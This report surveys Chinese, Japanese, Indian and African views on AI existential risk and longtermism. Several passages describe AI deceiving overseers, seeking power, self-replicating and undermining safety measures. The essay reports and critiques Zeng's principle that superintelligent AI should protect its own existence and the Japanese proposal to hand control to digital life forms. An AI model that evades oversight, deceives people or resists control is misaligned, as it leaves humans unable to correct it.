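Effective-altruist terms have been difficult to translate into Chinese. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, sounded foreign, and its word for altruism implied great self-sacrifice. It also resembled the name of a political ideology, which the government might dislike. One translation of "existential risk" (生存危机) differed by a single character from the Chinese title of a computer game (生化危机).

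Chinese writers also use more historical analogies and ancient quotations than English writers do. Todd suggested quoting Mozi, who around 400 BC taught "universal concern" for all people, where an English text would quote Singer. He didn't expect appeals for African charities to work well, since Chinese donors rarely give abroad and the government doesn't let foreign non-profits raise money in China.

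Todd also thought the available books were out of date. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* focused on charity and global health, while Todd and his colleagues had come to see global catastrophic risks and the long term as more urgent. So waiting was partly meant to ensure that Chinese readers first encountered a more longtermist version of the movement.

Todd wanted a local movement to adapt the ideas from scratch, and asked readers to imagine what MacAskill would have written if he were Chinese. In the meantime, he recommended talking in person to a few people with relevant expertise. A dedicated member who makes ten times the effort of a casual one, and uses it ten times as effectively, does a hundred times as much good.

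Some readers disagreed. David Moss, who now leads the EA Survey, replied that most of these arguments count against mass publicity rather than translation. He knew group leaders who wanted texts in their own language just to share with a few members. A Czech organiser pointed out that people able to start a group have other opportunities and may lose interest if they have to wait. He also thought that new groups might improve the ideas, but agreed that China was extremely difficult.

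Experience in German-speaking countries supported Todd's view. An organiser there reported that the press kept treating the movement as Singer's philosophy put into practice, and that many articles quoted Singer's views on infanticide.

A Chinese national living in the West broadly agreed with Todd but saw a danger in his alternative, because the Chinese government watches foreign social movements that recruit people. Missionary friends had told the commenter about ten years earlier that the police monitored their meetings. The commenter also noted that the most likely early members, students at elite universities and urban professionals, could read the English originals.

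*Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a post by gpcn, reports that a growing group of people interested in China and global priorities later helped to support Chinese editions of Russell's *Human Compatible* and Ord's *The Precipice*, though it still advises against broad outreach. Todd later wrote that he may have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, but he stood by his argument about China. He praised the Tianxia Fellowship there as an example of building a local team before investing heavily.

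This history makes the small number of Chinese respondents to the EA Survey harder to interpret. Some Chinese researchers may have heard the longtermist argument and rejected it, but others will never have heard it, because the people best placed to explain it chose not to.

### How Concordia AI presents itself

Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and foreign researchers working on AI safety. GovAI's profile of Tse describes it as a social enterprise for AI safety and governance, with offices in Beijing and Singapore. The Bush China Foundation's profile calls it a startup that aims to ensure AI is developed "safely and for the common good". Neither description mentions effective altruism or the far future.

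Concordia nevertheless has links with the movement. Tse is affiliated with GovAI, which began as part of Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Concordia staff have discussed their work on the Effective Altruism Forum. They also translated some of the main English texts on AI alignment and organised a lecture series on it for a Chinese audience, with speakers including the American researcher Paul Christiano.

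Tse has at least as many links with Chinese institutions. He advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai, sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, and serves as an AI expert for a national think tank. Someone in his position has good reason to avoid a label that sounds like a foreign ideology. Concordia may also find the label irrelevant, since much of its work is diplomacy. Kwan Yee Ng, one of its senior managers, worked with a professor of international relations at Peking University before joining, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

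Tse's public arguments are also about relations between states. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, he argues against the idea that America can neglect safety because China supposedly neglects it. He thinks this belief excuses a reckless race. An American who cares only about people alive today could accept his argument.

In a 2024 report on AI safety in China, Concordia AI describes Chinese experts discussing minimum funding for safety research, AI's effect on biosecurity, and red lines to avoid "existential risks".

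### Zeng Yi on red lines

Zeng, who publishes in English as Yi Zeng, works on brain-inspired AI and is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He founded a Center for Long-term AI, but his interest in the long term differs from longtermism.

*Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, uses some of Bostrom's ideas. Bostrom classifies risks by their scope (how many people and generations they affect) and their severity. The paper instead uses three measures: the share of humanity affected, the time needed to return to normal, and the harm to each person involved. An existential risk scores as high as possible on all three. The paper mentions Bostrom's view that such risks deserve attention even when unlikely, because they threaten humanity's entire future, but it doesn't estimate how many people that future might contain or calculate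 an expected value.

Instead, they ask where people could interrupt a disaster. In their model, an event triggers a failure in an AI system, the system starts to cause harm, and the harm then spreads until it threatens everyone. People can filter out dangerous triggers, react quickly to failures, or slow the spread. From this, Zeng and colleagues derive four red lines:

- AI must not bypass or mislead human oversight.
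- AI must not help anyone to carry out mass surveillance, control or manipulation without people's consent.
- AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure, such as power grids and financial systems, unless human operators authorise it.
- AI must not independently research weapons of mass destruction or other technologies without clear benefits for people.

The rule about surveillance and manipulation is notable because the authors work in Beijing. They allow exceptions where society has approved the action, either through individual consent or indirectly "from democratic processes". They also admit that many terms need better definitions. An AI system that manipulates millions of people through social media might not break any of the internet's formal rules.

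### Living in harmony with superintelligence

Red lines rest on distrust of AI, and Zeng thinks that in the long run people and AI will also need a relationship based on trust. He and his colleagues make the fullest case for this in Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. Their argument has roughly this structure:

1. People train today's AI systems by rating their answers, but they can't reliably rate the work of something much more intelligent than they are.
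2. A system that merely obeys rules doesn't understand why harm is bad, so it may behave well only on the surface.
3. In mammals, morality grew out of care for offspring, which later extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. It depends on a sense of self and on empathy.
4. So researchers should give AI a sense of self and empathy now, while people can still control it.
5. A superintelligence would have no good reason to keep values that serve only humans.
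6. So humans will have to change their values too, and work out shared ones together with AI.

To explain the second step, Zeng and colleagues turn to the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529). Wang taught that the mind in itself has neither good nor evil, that both appear when we form intentions, and that conscience can tell them apart. In Zeng's view, an untrained AI system likewise has neither, and training on human data introduces both. Developers then try to teach the system to know good from evil by rating its answers. Zeng thinks this can't succeed, because knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and only something with a self can think.

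The proposal to change human values comes partly from a Confucian idea of reciprocity. In the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), Zeng and two co-authors write that humans shouldn't do to other kinds of life what they wouldn't want done to themselves. They think that if people can't live in harmony with animals and plants, a more intelligent form of life is less likely to live in harmony with people. They would forbid humans to threaten the survival of superintelligent AI for human benefit, unless there is an extreme risk to human existence.

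Zeng sees the danger in a bad relationship between different kinds of beings, which humans share responsibility for repairing. This reasoning is very different from adding up future lives. *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020) lists "Harmonious AI" as a separate school of thought, alongside the "Friendly AI" of Yudkowsky's institute in Berkeley.

Zeng and many Western safety researchers mainly disagree about whether intelligence brings kindness. Zeng and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that a superintelligence would surpass humans in every mental ability, and so would probably surpass them in empathy and altruism. According to the orthogonality thesis, this doesn't follow, because a system could understand our feelings perfectly and use that understanding against us. Zeng and colleagues accept part of this objection in their 2025 paper. They note that language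 models can already create false beliefs in others, and conclude that empathy isn't enough without outside supervision and red lines.

Giving AI a self could also make it more dangerous. Under the 2023 principles, superintelligent AI should protect its own existence as long as it doesn't endanger others. Many safety researchers fear this motive. Zeng would answer that a system can't care about others unless it can tell them apart from itself. So far the evidence for his approach comes from small experiments with robots and simulated agents that are far from superintelligent, though some of them put another's interests before their own.

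Zeng emphasizes harmony but also takes the risks of superintelligence seriously. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he asks what will happen if superintelligence turns out "super-malevolent" instead of "super-altruistic", and says it is better to slow down than to rush into an irreversible situation. He also endorsed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, writing that "it takes the World to save ourselves and our next generations", which is a much more modest concern than longtermism.

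### Other Chinese philosophers

Zeng has contrasted his view with a picture of AI as a competitor or enemy. His talk slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, associate that picture with most Western countries. This generalization is too simple, since the Centre for European Policy Studies and Mistral's chief executive both reject the picture.

Chinese philosophy doesn't produce a single attitude to AI. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song uses Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism to explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed than their Western counterparts. Zeng draws on the same three traditions but is alarmed. The traditions may influence how people picture a good future with AI, but they don't determine how dangerous people think it is.

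Other Chinese academics work on similar questions. In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia wants to replace "value alignment" with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. A group of ethicists at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026), a report on the risks of superintelligence. According to the university, the report's nine expert advisers came from philosophy, law, technical standards and journalism, so interest in the subject extends beyond computer scientists.

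The Hong Kong philosopher Brian Wong argues for cooperation between China and the United States from national interest, and his argument doesn't require concern for distant generations. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) argues that misaligned AI could threaten humanity's existence, so the two rivals have a strong shared interest in assessing the risks together and stopping malicious users.

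### What the joint statements give as reasons

The most prominent Chinese warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the tech company Baidu, convened the first meeting with the Western scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The table summarises the four statements from the meetings, using the organisers' account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and Futurism's quotations from the Venice statement.

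| Meeting | Danger | What the scientists want |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | "Unacceptable risks to humanity" from uncontrolled AI development | Coordinated safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Bans on AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
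| Venice, September 2024 | "Catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" from loss of control or malicious use | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that already undermine their makers' safety measures | Testing before and after release, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design |

None of these reasons depends on how many people might live in the far future. In Beijing, the scientists compared AI to nuclear weapons and said that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped prevent thermonuclear war. In Venice, they called AI safety a "global public good", a term economists use for something that benefits every country, whoever pays for it. Governments are tempted to spend too little on such a good and rely on others to fund it, so they need an agreement.

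The Beijing statement comes closest to longtermism. It uses Bostrom's term "existential risk", and Ord signed it. But a person can use the term without accepting longtermism.

The wording of a joint statement is also a poor guide to what its signatories think privately, because it can include only what everyone will sign. In the discussion of *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, one of the call's organisers explained that they had deliberately not centred the message on extinction, because most heads of state and organisations would then have refused to sign. Organisers could easily leave out longtermism for similar reasons.

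Signatories can also disagree with parts of a statement. Zeng signed the Beijing red lines, but he and his colleagues call them "somewhat ad hoc" and say the lines lack a theory to justify them. They present their own four red lines as a framework that covers the same dangers and adds mass surveillance and manipulation.

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists 24 people under the Beijing statement, 13 of whom are Chinese. Eight of the 13 work at universities or research institutes, four come from companies, and one, Fu Ying, is a former diplomat. They include some of the most powerful people in Chinese AI, so concern about extreme risks is not confined to outsiders. But people who don't take such risks seriously are less likely to attend these meetings. AI Impacts' survey is better evidence of ordinary researchers' opinions, though it combined China with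 the rest of Asia.

### Chinese officials and companies

In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang says that many governments, including China's, have used the dialogues' statements as a reference when writing their rules. He helped start the dialogues, so he isn't a neutral judge of their success.

Officials use some of the same language. In WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the Chinese hosts say that AI must always remain under human control. A Chinese initiative from April 2026, reported by China Daily, makes the same demand and calls humanity's common well-being the fundamental principle of AI research. The dangers it highlights include false information, privacy leaks and the abuse of algorithms.

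MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, which has given some of the starkest warnings about extinction, collects similar remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). But an official who uses the phrase "human control" may be worried about an AI takeover, or may want the authorities to be able to supervise what AI systems tell people.

There is less evidence about companies. The chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI signed the Beijing statement, as did ByteDance's head of research, and a co-founder of Stepfun signed the Shanghai statement. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets priorities for safety research, lists a Huawei employee. It argues for more investment because revenues from the most advanced models have grown by over 400% in a year, while safety incidents now affect millions of users. These signatures show that some executives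 are willing to discuss the danger in public, but not how much their companies spend on reducing it.

### A Japanese proposal to hand over control

Hiroshi Yamakawa and Yutaka Matsuo, two AI researchers at the University of Tokyo, accept much of the Western case for existential risk and reach a conclusion that most Western safety researchers would reject. Yamakawa and Matsuo, in *Life revolution scenario*, argue roughly as follows:

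1. Intelligence creates technology, and technology increases intelligence, so progress speeds up and nobody can reverse it.
2. As technology spreads, more states and individuals gain the power to cause enormous destruction.
3. If those in control use that power against each other, they could destroy the whole biosphere.
4. Humans may also lose their dominant position to AI that is more intelligent than they are.
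5. A society of digital life forms could keep life going after this technological explosion.
6. So humans should hand over control to such a society.

Yamakawa and Matsuo cite Bostrom on existential risk, and in one respect they look further ahead than most longtermists, since they aim to make life eternal. But they want life to continue whether or not humans stay in charge. Jonas, who thought that humanity itself ought to continue to exist, would probably have objected to risking its survival. Zeng also expects humans to stop being the most intelligent beings, but he wants them to share the future with AI and to keep making the final decisions for as long as AI remains controllable.

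The fifth step is the weakest. Digital beings might fight wars over energy and computing power, or compete for them in other ways, and they could copy themselves much faster than humans can. To prefer them as rulers, we would need good evidence that they would be more peaceful than we are. If researchers knew how to guarantee that they would be, they would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

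The scenario shows that someone can take Western arguments about AI risk seriously without wanting humans to stay in control. Two researchers can't speak for their colleagues, and their paper doesn't show what members of Japan's alignment groups think of longtermism. It would also be a mistake to infer those members' views from cultural generalisations. Zeng's slides present *wa*, the Japanese ideal of group harmony, as support for living peacefully with AI, but he is a Chinese researcher interpreting a Japanese idea.

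The Japanese government has treated AI safety mainly as a technical matter. Its AI safety institute was one of ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which describes its members as technical organisations. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony also contributed to the 2024 interim edition of the international scientific report on AI safety. Neither fact shows whether Japanese officials or companies think extinction is likely.

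### India and the New Delhi summit

A common objection to talk of extinction is that only rich countries can afford to worry about it. The objection usually runs like this:

1. Poverty, disease and discrimination by existing AI systems are harming people now, whereas extinction is speculative.
2. Companies in a few rich countries build the most advanced systems and make most of the money from them.
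3. Attention to extinction leaves less time and money for the problems of poorer countries.
4. So poorer countries should put other problems first.

The second point can also support the opposite conclusion, because a country that doesn't control the technology has a particularly strong reason to demand international rules for those who do. The third point depends on the proposal, since a treaty that limits dangerous systems would cost India much less than a large research programme of its own.

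In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Britain had called the first summit in this series, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit, and the new name suggests a broader agenda. Extreme risks were still discussed. A group of scientists led by Bengio prepared the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) in time for the meeting. The announcement quoted Bengio's warning that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities (International AI Safety Report, 2026).

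One session dealt with how countries could coordinate on safety. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo wanted better tools for testing AI systems, and Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo wanted lasting institutions. Another speaker called for AI development to slow down until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Digital Watch reports that the panel considered the next 12 to 24 months critical because AI systems might soon become too capable for existing methods of testing and control. The panel also discussed what countries that don't lead in AI could do.

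The session gives little idea of what Indian researchers think, since the ministers came from Singapore and Malaysia. The summit's best-known argument about extreme risks was also between foreigners, Altman and Mensch. CeSIA seems to have been unimpressed by the outcome. The title of its newsletter means "Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI", and the Indian organisers called the summit's seven themes "chakras".

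Some Indian researchers have taken part in international work on these risks. Balaraman Ravindran, of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, contributed to the same 2024 interim report as Kitano and Zeng. The report covers many kinds of risk, so his contribution doesn't mean that he considers extinction likely or disagrees with those who call extinction a rich-country concern. The two large surveys of AI researchers don't show what Indian researchers think either, because neither published separate answers for India.

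The Indian public, at least, doesn't seem to find the subject foreign. In Hiromitsu and colleagues' survey, the Indian participants, most of them urban graduates, were more likely than the Americans to find human survival a persuasive reason to ban a dangerous technology.

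## What do African researchers accept and reject?

African researchers who write about AI safety seldom deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. More often they object that this danger gets attention ahead of harms Africans already face. Some reject longtermism by name, and a few defend it. Many of these writers study policy, law or philosophy, so African computer scientists may think differently. Neither of the two large surveys of AI researchers published separate results for Africa.

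### A continental agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, August 2025) is the fullest African statement on the subject. Seven of its 25 authors work at the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa and four at the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. Five list institutions in Britain, Canada or Luxembourg.

Segun and colleagues define AI safety broadly, as a field that deals with the "security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, and existential risks" of the most advanced models. Existential risk comes last in the list, and they hardly return to it. They divide risks into "immediate" and "remote", and describe remote risks as long-term and potentially catastrophic.

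The division between immediate and catastrophic risks is questionable, because a catastrophe could also happen soon. If someone used AI to design a deadly virus next year, countries with weak health systems would be among the least prepared.

Segun and colleagues take their main categories (malicious use, malfunction and effects on society as a whole) from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In that report, loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, is a kind of malfunction. Segun and colleagues instead use the phrase in a heading about military uses, under which they discuss drones that might kill civilians by accident, mercenaries who use AI without oversight, and extremists who might hijack AI-enabled weapons. They are mainly worried about people misusing machines or failing to supervise them.

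Most of the paper is about harms that have already begun. During Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives and ask for mobile money. Meta's automated moderation failed to catch hate speech during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. That war was one of the deadliest of this century, so an "immediate" harm can also be very large, although it is hard to say how many deaths better moderation would have prevented.

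Segun and colleagues also argue from history that Africans should set their own priorities. Colonial states and later technology companies have undermined African sovereignty, and American and Chinese companies now supply much of the continent's computing. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. An African government might therefore reasonably distrust a ranking of risks made in Oxford or San Francisco, even if the ranking were correct.

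They propose five things:

- policies that protect the human rights of the people most exposed to AI's economic and social harms
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

None of these depends on longtermism, which the paper doesn't discuss. But the institute could also help with catastrophic risks, since Segun and colleagues want it to get enough computing power to test the most advanced models. Engineers who can test a model for propaganda in Oromo could learn to check whether it gives instructions for making a weapon in that language.

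Few governments have started on any of this. In an index of responsible AI, researchers found evidence of work on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. They finished collecting data in November 2023, so the index leaves out later efforts such as South Africa's 2024 draft policy. At a webinar about the paper, speakers again stressed weak cybersecurity and governance, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025).

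### Taking the risk seriously without longtermism

Caesar Atuire, a Ghanaian philosopher with posts at the University of Ghana and Oxford, rejects longtermism openly. Atuire wrote *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) with the American bioethicist Nancy Jecker, who also has a post in Johannesburg, and three others who work in North America. We can't tell which of its arguments are Atuire's. The main one runs roughly as follows:

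1. AI might cause human extinction, but nobody can estimate the probability from past cases.
2. Nuclear weapons, drug-resistant infections and climate change are at least as likely to become existential threats.
3. AI could also bring enormous benefits, such as new antibiotics, and it already harms people through bias, false information and loss of privacy.
4. Warnings about extinction attract so much attention that they push these other subjects aside.
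5. So we should take existential risk from AI seriously, but alongside these subjects rather than ahead of them.

Jecker and colleagues call the second step a plausible assumption and give little evidence for it. Ord would disagree, since his rough estimate of the risk from climate change, one in a thousand, is a hundredth of his estimate for AI. Even if the second step is true, it is mainly a reason to do more about nuclear weapons and climate change, and doesn't justify doing less about AI.

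The fourth step is a factual claim, and one of their own sources counts against it. They cite a 2023 poll by the journal Nature of 1,600 scientists, in which 58% said that AI tools could entrench bias in research and 55% said they could make fraud easier. These scientists were evidently still thinking about present harms, even though warnings about extinction became front-page news that year. The poll didn't cover politicians and donors, who may be easier to distract.

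They suggest reducing existential risk with a formula that engineers use for ordinary hazards:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Halving the hazard, the exposure or the vulnerability halves the risk. A company can reduce the hazard by building a culture of safety and reduce exposure by making a system safe early in its development, while a government can reduce vulnerability by preparing for crises. People can use this formula without counting future generations. It is less helpful for an AI system that escapes control worldwide, because everyone would be exposed and few preparations would help. People would then have to concentrate on reducing the hazard, as alignment researchers already do.

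### Ubuntu and future generations

Jecker and colleagues have several objections to longtermism itself. They object that its best-known advocates claim to speak for all humanity, although most of them are white men from rich countries. They also make the familiar argument that people who never come to exist aren't wronged by it. This argument doesn't affect the case for protecting people alive today.

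They also argue that longtermism relies on utilitarianism, which they consider a characteristically Western view, and that a universal ethic should take account of other traditions. Their main example is ubuntu, an ethic from sub-Saharan Africa that they describe as putting family first. Utilitarians start with impartial duties to everyone, whereas ubuntu starts with relationships. Under ubuntu, it can therefore be right to favour those close to you, including people alive today. It may also be wrong to sacrifice one member of a group to help many others, because belonging to the group gives each person a very high value.

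Future people can still matter on this view. Jecker and colleagues cite the philosopher Kevin Behrens, who finds in African thought the idea that past, present and future generations belong to one community. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to prevent extinction, because it would end the whole community, including what its ancestors began. This reason is similar to Dupuy's and doesn't depend on how many people might live in the future. It probably wouldn't persuade anyone to neglect a sick relative for the sake of people in the distant future.

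Jecker and colleagues say they only mean to illustrate what a more inclusive ethic might look like, and Ubuntu is one of many African traditions. South Africans in Hiromitsu and colleagues' survey were at least as favourable to the utilitarian principle as Americans, so it would be a mistake to assume that an AI researcher in Cape Town dislikes utilitarian reasoning.

The team was less balanced in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), a blog post about the article. They write that the remedy for AI's harms is "not to direct our gaze to the distant future", but to work with people who have been left behind. They also describe 80,000 Hours as a way to choose a high-paying career, the outdated impression that Todd had complained about in 2018. Jecker, Atuire and others returned to the subject in *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)*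 (December 2024).

Other researchers think bioethicists can care about both justice and the distant future. In *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, published in the same journal, Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) call for a "multigenerational bioethics". They open with MacAskill's statement that future people count, followed by Torres's description of longtermism as perhaps the world's most dangerous secular belief system.

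### The TESCREAL argument

Torres, an American philosopher and former longtermist, developed this criticism with Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who spent two decades in Silicon Valley. Gebru now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), according to Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru*. Only Gebru is African, and the two write mostly about British and American history, so their argument shouldn't be treated as an African view of AI risk.

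TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four all involve using technology to go beyond present human limits, for example by enhancing people, creating superintelligence or settling space. The argument of Gebru and Torres, partly as DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises it, has these steps:

1. The seven ideologies share a history, overlap in their ideas and have many prominent supporters in common.
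2. They have roots in the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, partly through transhumanism.
3. The prejudices of that movement, including racism, sexism and hostility to disabled people, are still widespread among people trying to build general AI.
4. As a result, their AI systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them avoid accountability.
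5. So researchers should build systems for defined tasks, which they can test for safety, and stop trying to build general AI.

Gebru's earlier research is good evidence that AI systems can harm some groups more than others. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that identifies gender from photographs and found error rates of up to 34.7% for dark-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for light-skinned men. But this software was built for a defined task, and it was discriminatory without any plan for superintelligence. The study does support the last step in another way. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the errors because the software had one clear job, and it is much harder to test a system that is supposed to do everything.

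*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022) also argues that the movement has created a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is some evidence for this. But it doesn't show that the race would have been slower without effective altruists, because Google and other large companies had their own reasons to compete.

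### Guilt by association, and lumping people together

Critics often reply that Gebru and Torres establish only guilt by association, because an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Gebru and Torres can answer that they are also making a claim about people today. If their third step is true, the history helps explain a present problem. But they need evidence about present attitudes, such as a comparison between people who work on general AI and other engineers, and the history can't provide that.

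In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label “TESCREAL” can be useful. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths, but both believe that AI will largely determine the future and that our descendants should spread to the stars. An outsider may notice these shared assumptions more easily than people who argue about AI every day. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views covered by the label as if they held them all.

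The EA Survey supports Brennan on this, because many respondents rejected the idea that most of the future's value lies in digital minds. In its summary of the paper, the organisation Globaia cautions that not everyone associated with the ideologies believes all of the views, and that many people working on AI are unaware of their connection to them. This caveat makes the argument fairer but weaker, because it is harder to explain engineers' behaviour by an ideology they have never heard of.

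Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever they think about future generations. This seems right about the choice between those two causes, but it doesn't answer Gebru's complaint about power, because people who agree on the danger can still disagree about whether a few companies should be allowed to build the technology.

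Gebru and Torres also agree with some of their opponents on policy. They don't want anyone to build general AI, and neither does Yudkowsky, at least for now. A government would need much the same inspectors and penalties whether it banned general AI to protect marginalised groups or to prevent extinction.

### What safety researchers publish about race

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro argue that AI safety researchers rarely write about anti-Black racism because of the field's intellectual roots, citing Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL argument. Silva works in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, and Oduro in New York, so the paper doesn't represent researchers in Africa either. The paper also draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he stood for all of humanity.

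To test this, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted only work on dangers from highly capable systems as AI safety, and work on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy as AI ethics.

| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
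| All papers, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 |

If safety papers had named Black communities as often as ethics papers did, about 40 would have done so. But the definitions produce part of this gap. The models generally assigned papers on social bias to ethics, so most papers about racism could not have counted as safety papers. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem. They also checked how each abstract described racial harm, regardless of the paper's category. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety. This is better evidence that the two subjects have separate vocabularies.

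Leaving race out of a paper isn't evidence of a link to eugenics. Someone who studies how to read a neural network's internal workings may not mention race because the method has no obvious connection with it, and readers can't identify an author's prejudices from titles and abstracts.

The study also gives mixed support to the claim that fear of extinction crowds out other work. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, and their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7%, but their share at the technical conferences had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Only 28 safety papers were mainly about AI systems that deceive people, methods for controlling AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most of the other safety papers dealt with understanding models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Such work can help make ordinary chatbots more reliable as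 well as help prevent a catastrophe.

### A Nigerian defence of longtermism

Some Africans find longtermism useful for thinking about institutions at home. A community organiser in Nigeria who also works on AI safety wrote *Longtermism and Global AI Governance* for an essay competition on the Effective Altruism Forum. The organiser comes from a place where institutions often struggle to plan even ten years ahead, and was struck by the claim that our actions can shape the lives of generations we will never meet.

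The essay calls for training AI policy specialists in poorer countries, creating councils on long-term technological risks within bodies such as the African Union, and giving poorer countries real influence over global rules. It notes that Africa will have about 2.5 billion people by 2050, more than a quarter of the world's population. This makes Africans' welfare important by longtermists' own standards. Beckstead had used longtermist reasoning to favour saving lives in rich countries, so the same philosophy can support very different conclusions about Africa.

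The organiser also considers an objection longtermists might raise, that money would do more good near the leading AI companies. If a misaligned AI appeared tomorrow, the organiser concedes, those companies would matter most. But if AI changes society gradually, who governs it and who benefits matter just as much. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the case for spending money in Abuja depend on how quickly AI develops. A longtermist who expects superintelligence within three years would probably still prefer to spend the money in California.

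A commenter replied that longtermism was deeply worrying because it felt "too confined to that intellectual circle" and detached from reality. The commenter wrote that poorer countries already face hunger, unemployment and weak infrastructure, so a philosophy that neglects the present could harm them. Longtermists, in the commenter's view, would have to learn to work in "two time zones at once".

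The organiser largely agreed that nobody can talk about protecting the year 2500 if people in 2025 go without food or schooling, but added that institutions built only for 2025 may fail when circumstances change. The two mostly agreed by the end, partly because the organiser was defending a mild version of longtermism. Someone could support better-trained officials and stronger regional bodies without caring about the year 2500. A strong longtermist would have to accept neglecting some of today's hunger if the money could reduce extinction risk more, and the organiser seems unwilling to do that.

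Another forum essay, *Essays on longtermism*, links Africa to the danger of AI systems that seek power. It says we can already glimpse this danger where algorithms set crop prices or manage water. These are better examples of dependence on automated decisions, since a pricing program can ruin a farmer without seeking power.

These are the opinions of a few people who chose to write on effective altruists' own website, so they can't show how common such views are in Nigeria or elsewhere. People active in the movement's African groups may also have different priorities from African AI researchers.

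### Working on catastrophic risk in Nairobi

Some African researchers, such as those at the ILINA Program in Nairobi, work on catastrophic risk from AI. The program describes itself as a platform for Africans "to learn, conduct research and take action on AI safety". This description mentions neither longtermism nor effective altruism.

Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, trained as a lawyer in Nairobi and at Harvard and is studying for a doctorate at Cambridge. According to *Cecil Abungu*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Abungu has worked on how developing countries can help govern catastrophic risks from AI and on traditional African thought about the long-term future. This work suggests an interest in the questions longtermists ask, but it doesn't show whether Abungu accepts their answers.

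Abungu also wrote a 2024 paper with four colleagues on why countries in the Global South need to care about highly capable AI. Segun and colleagues cite it when they write that AI's risks to African communities may be more severe because of existing vulnerabilities. This reasoning applies to extreme risks as well as ordinary ones. A country with few hospitals and weak computer security would have more trouble surviving an engineered pandemic or a large cyberattack, even if it had no advanced AI of its own.

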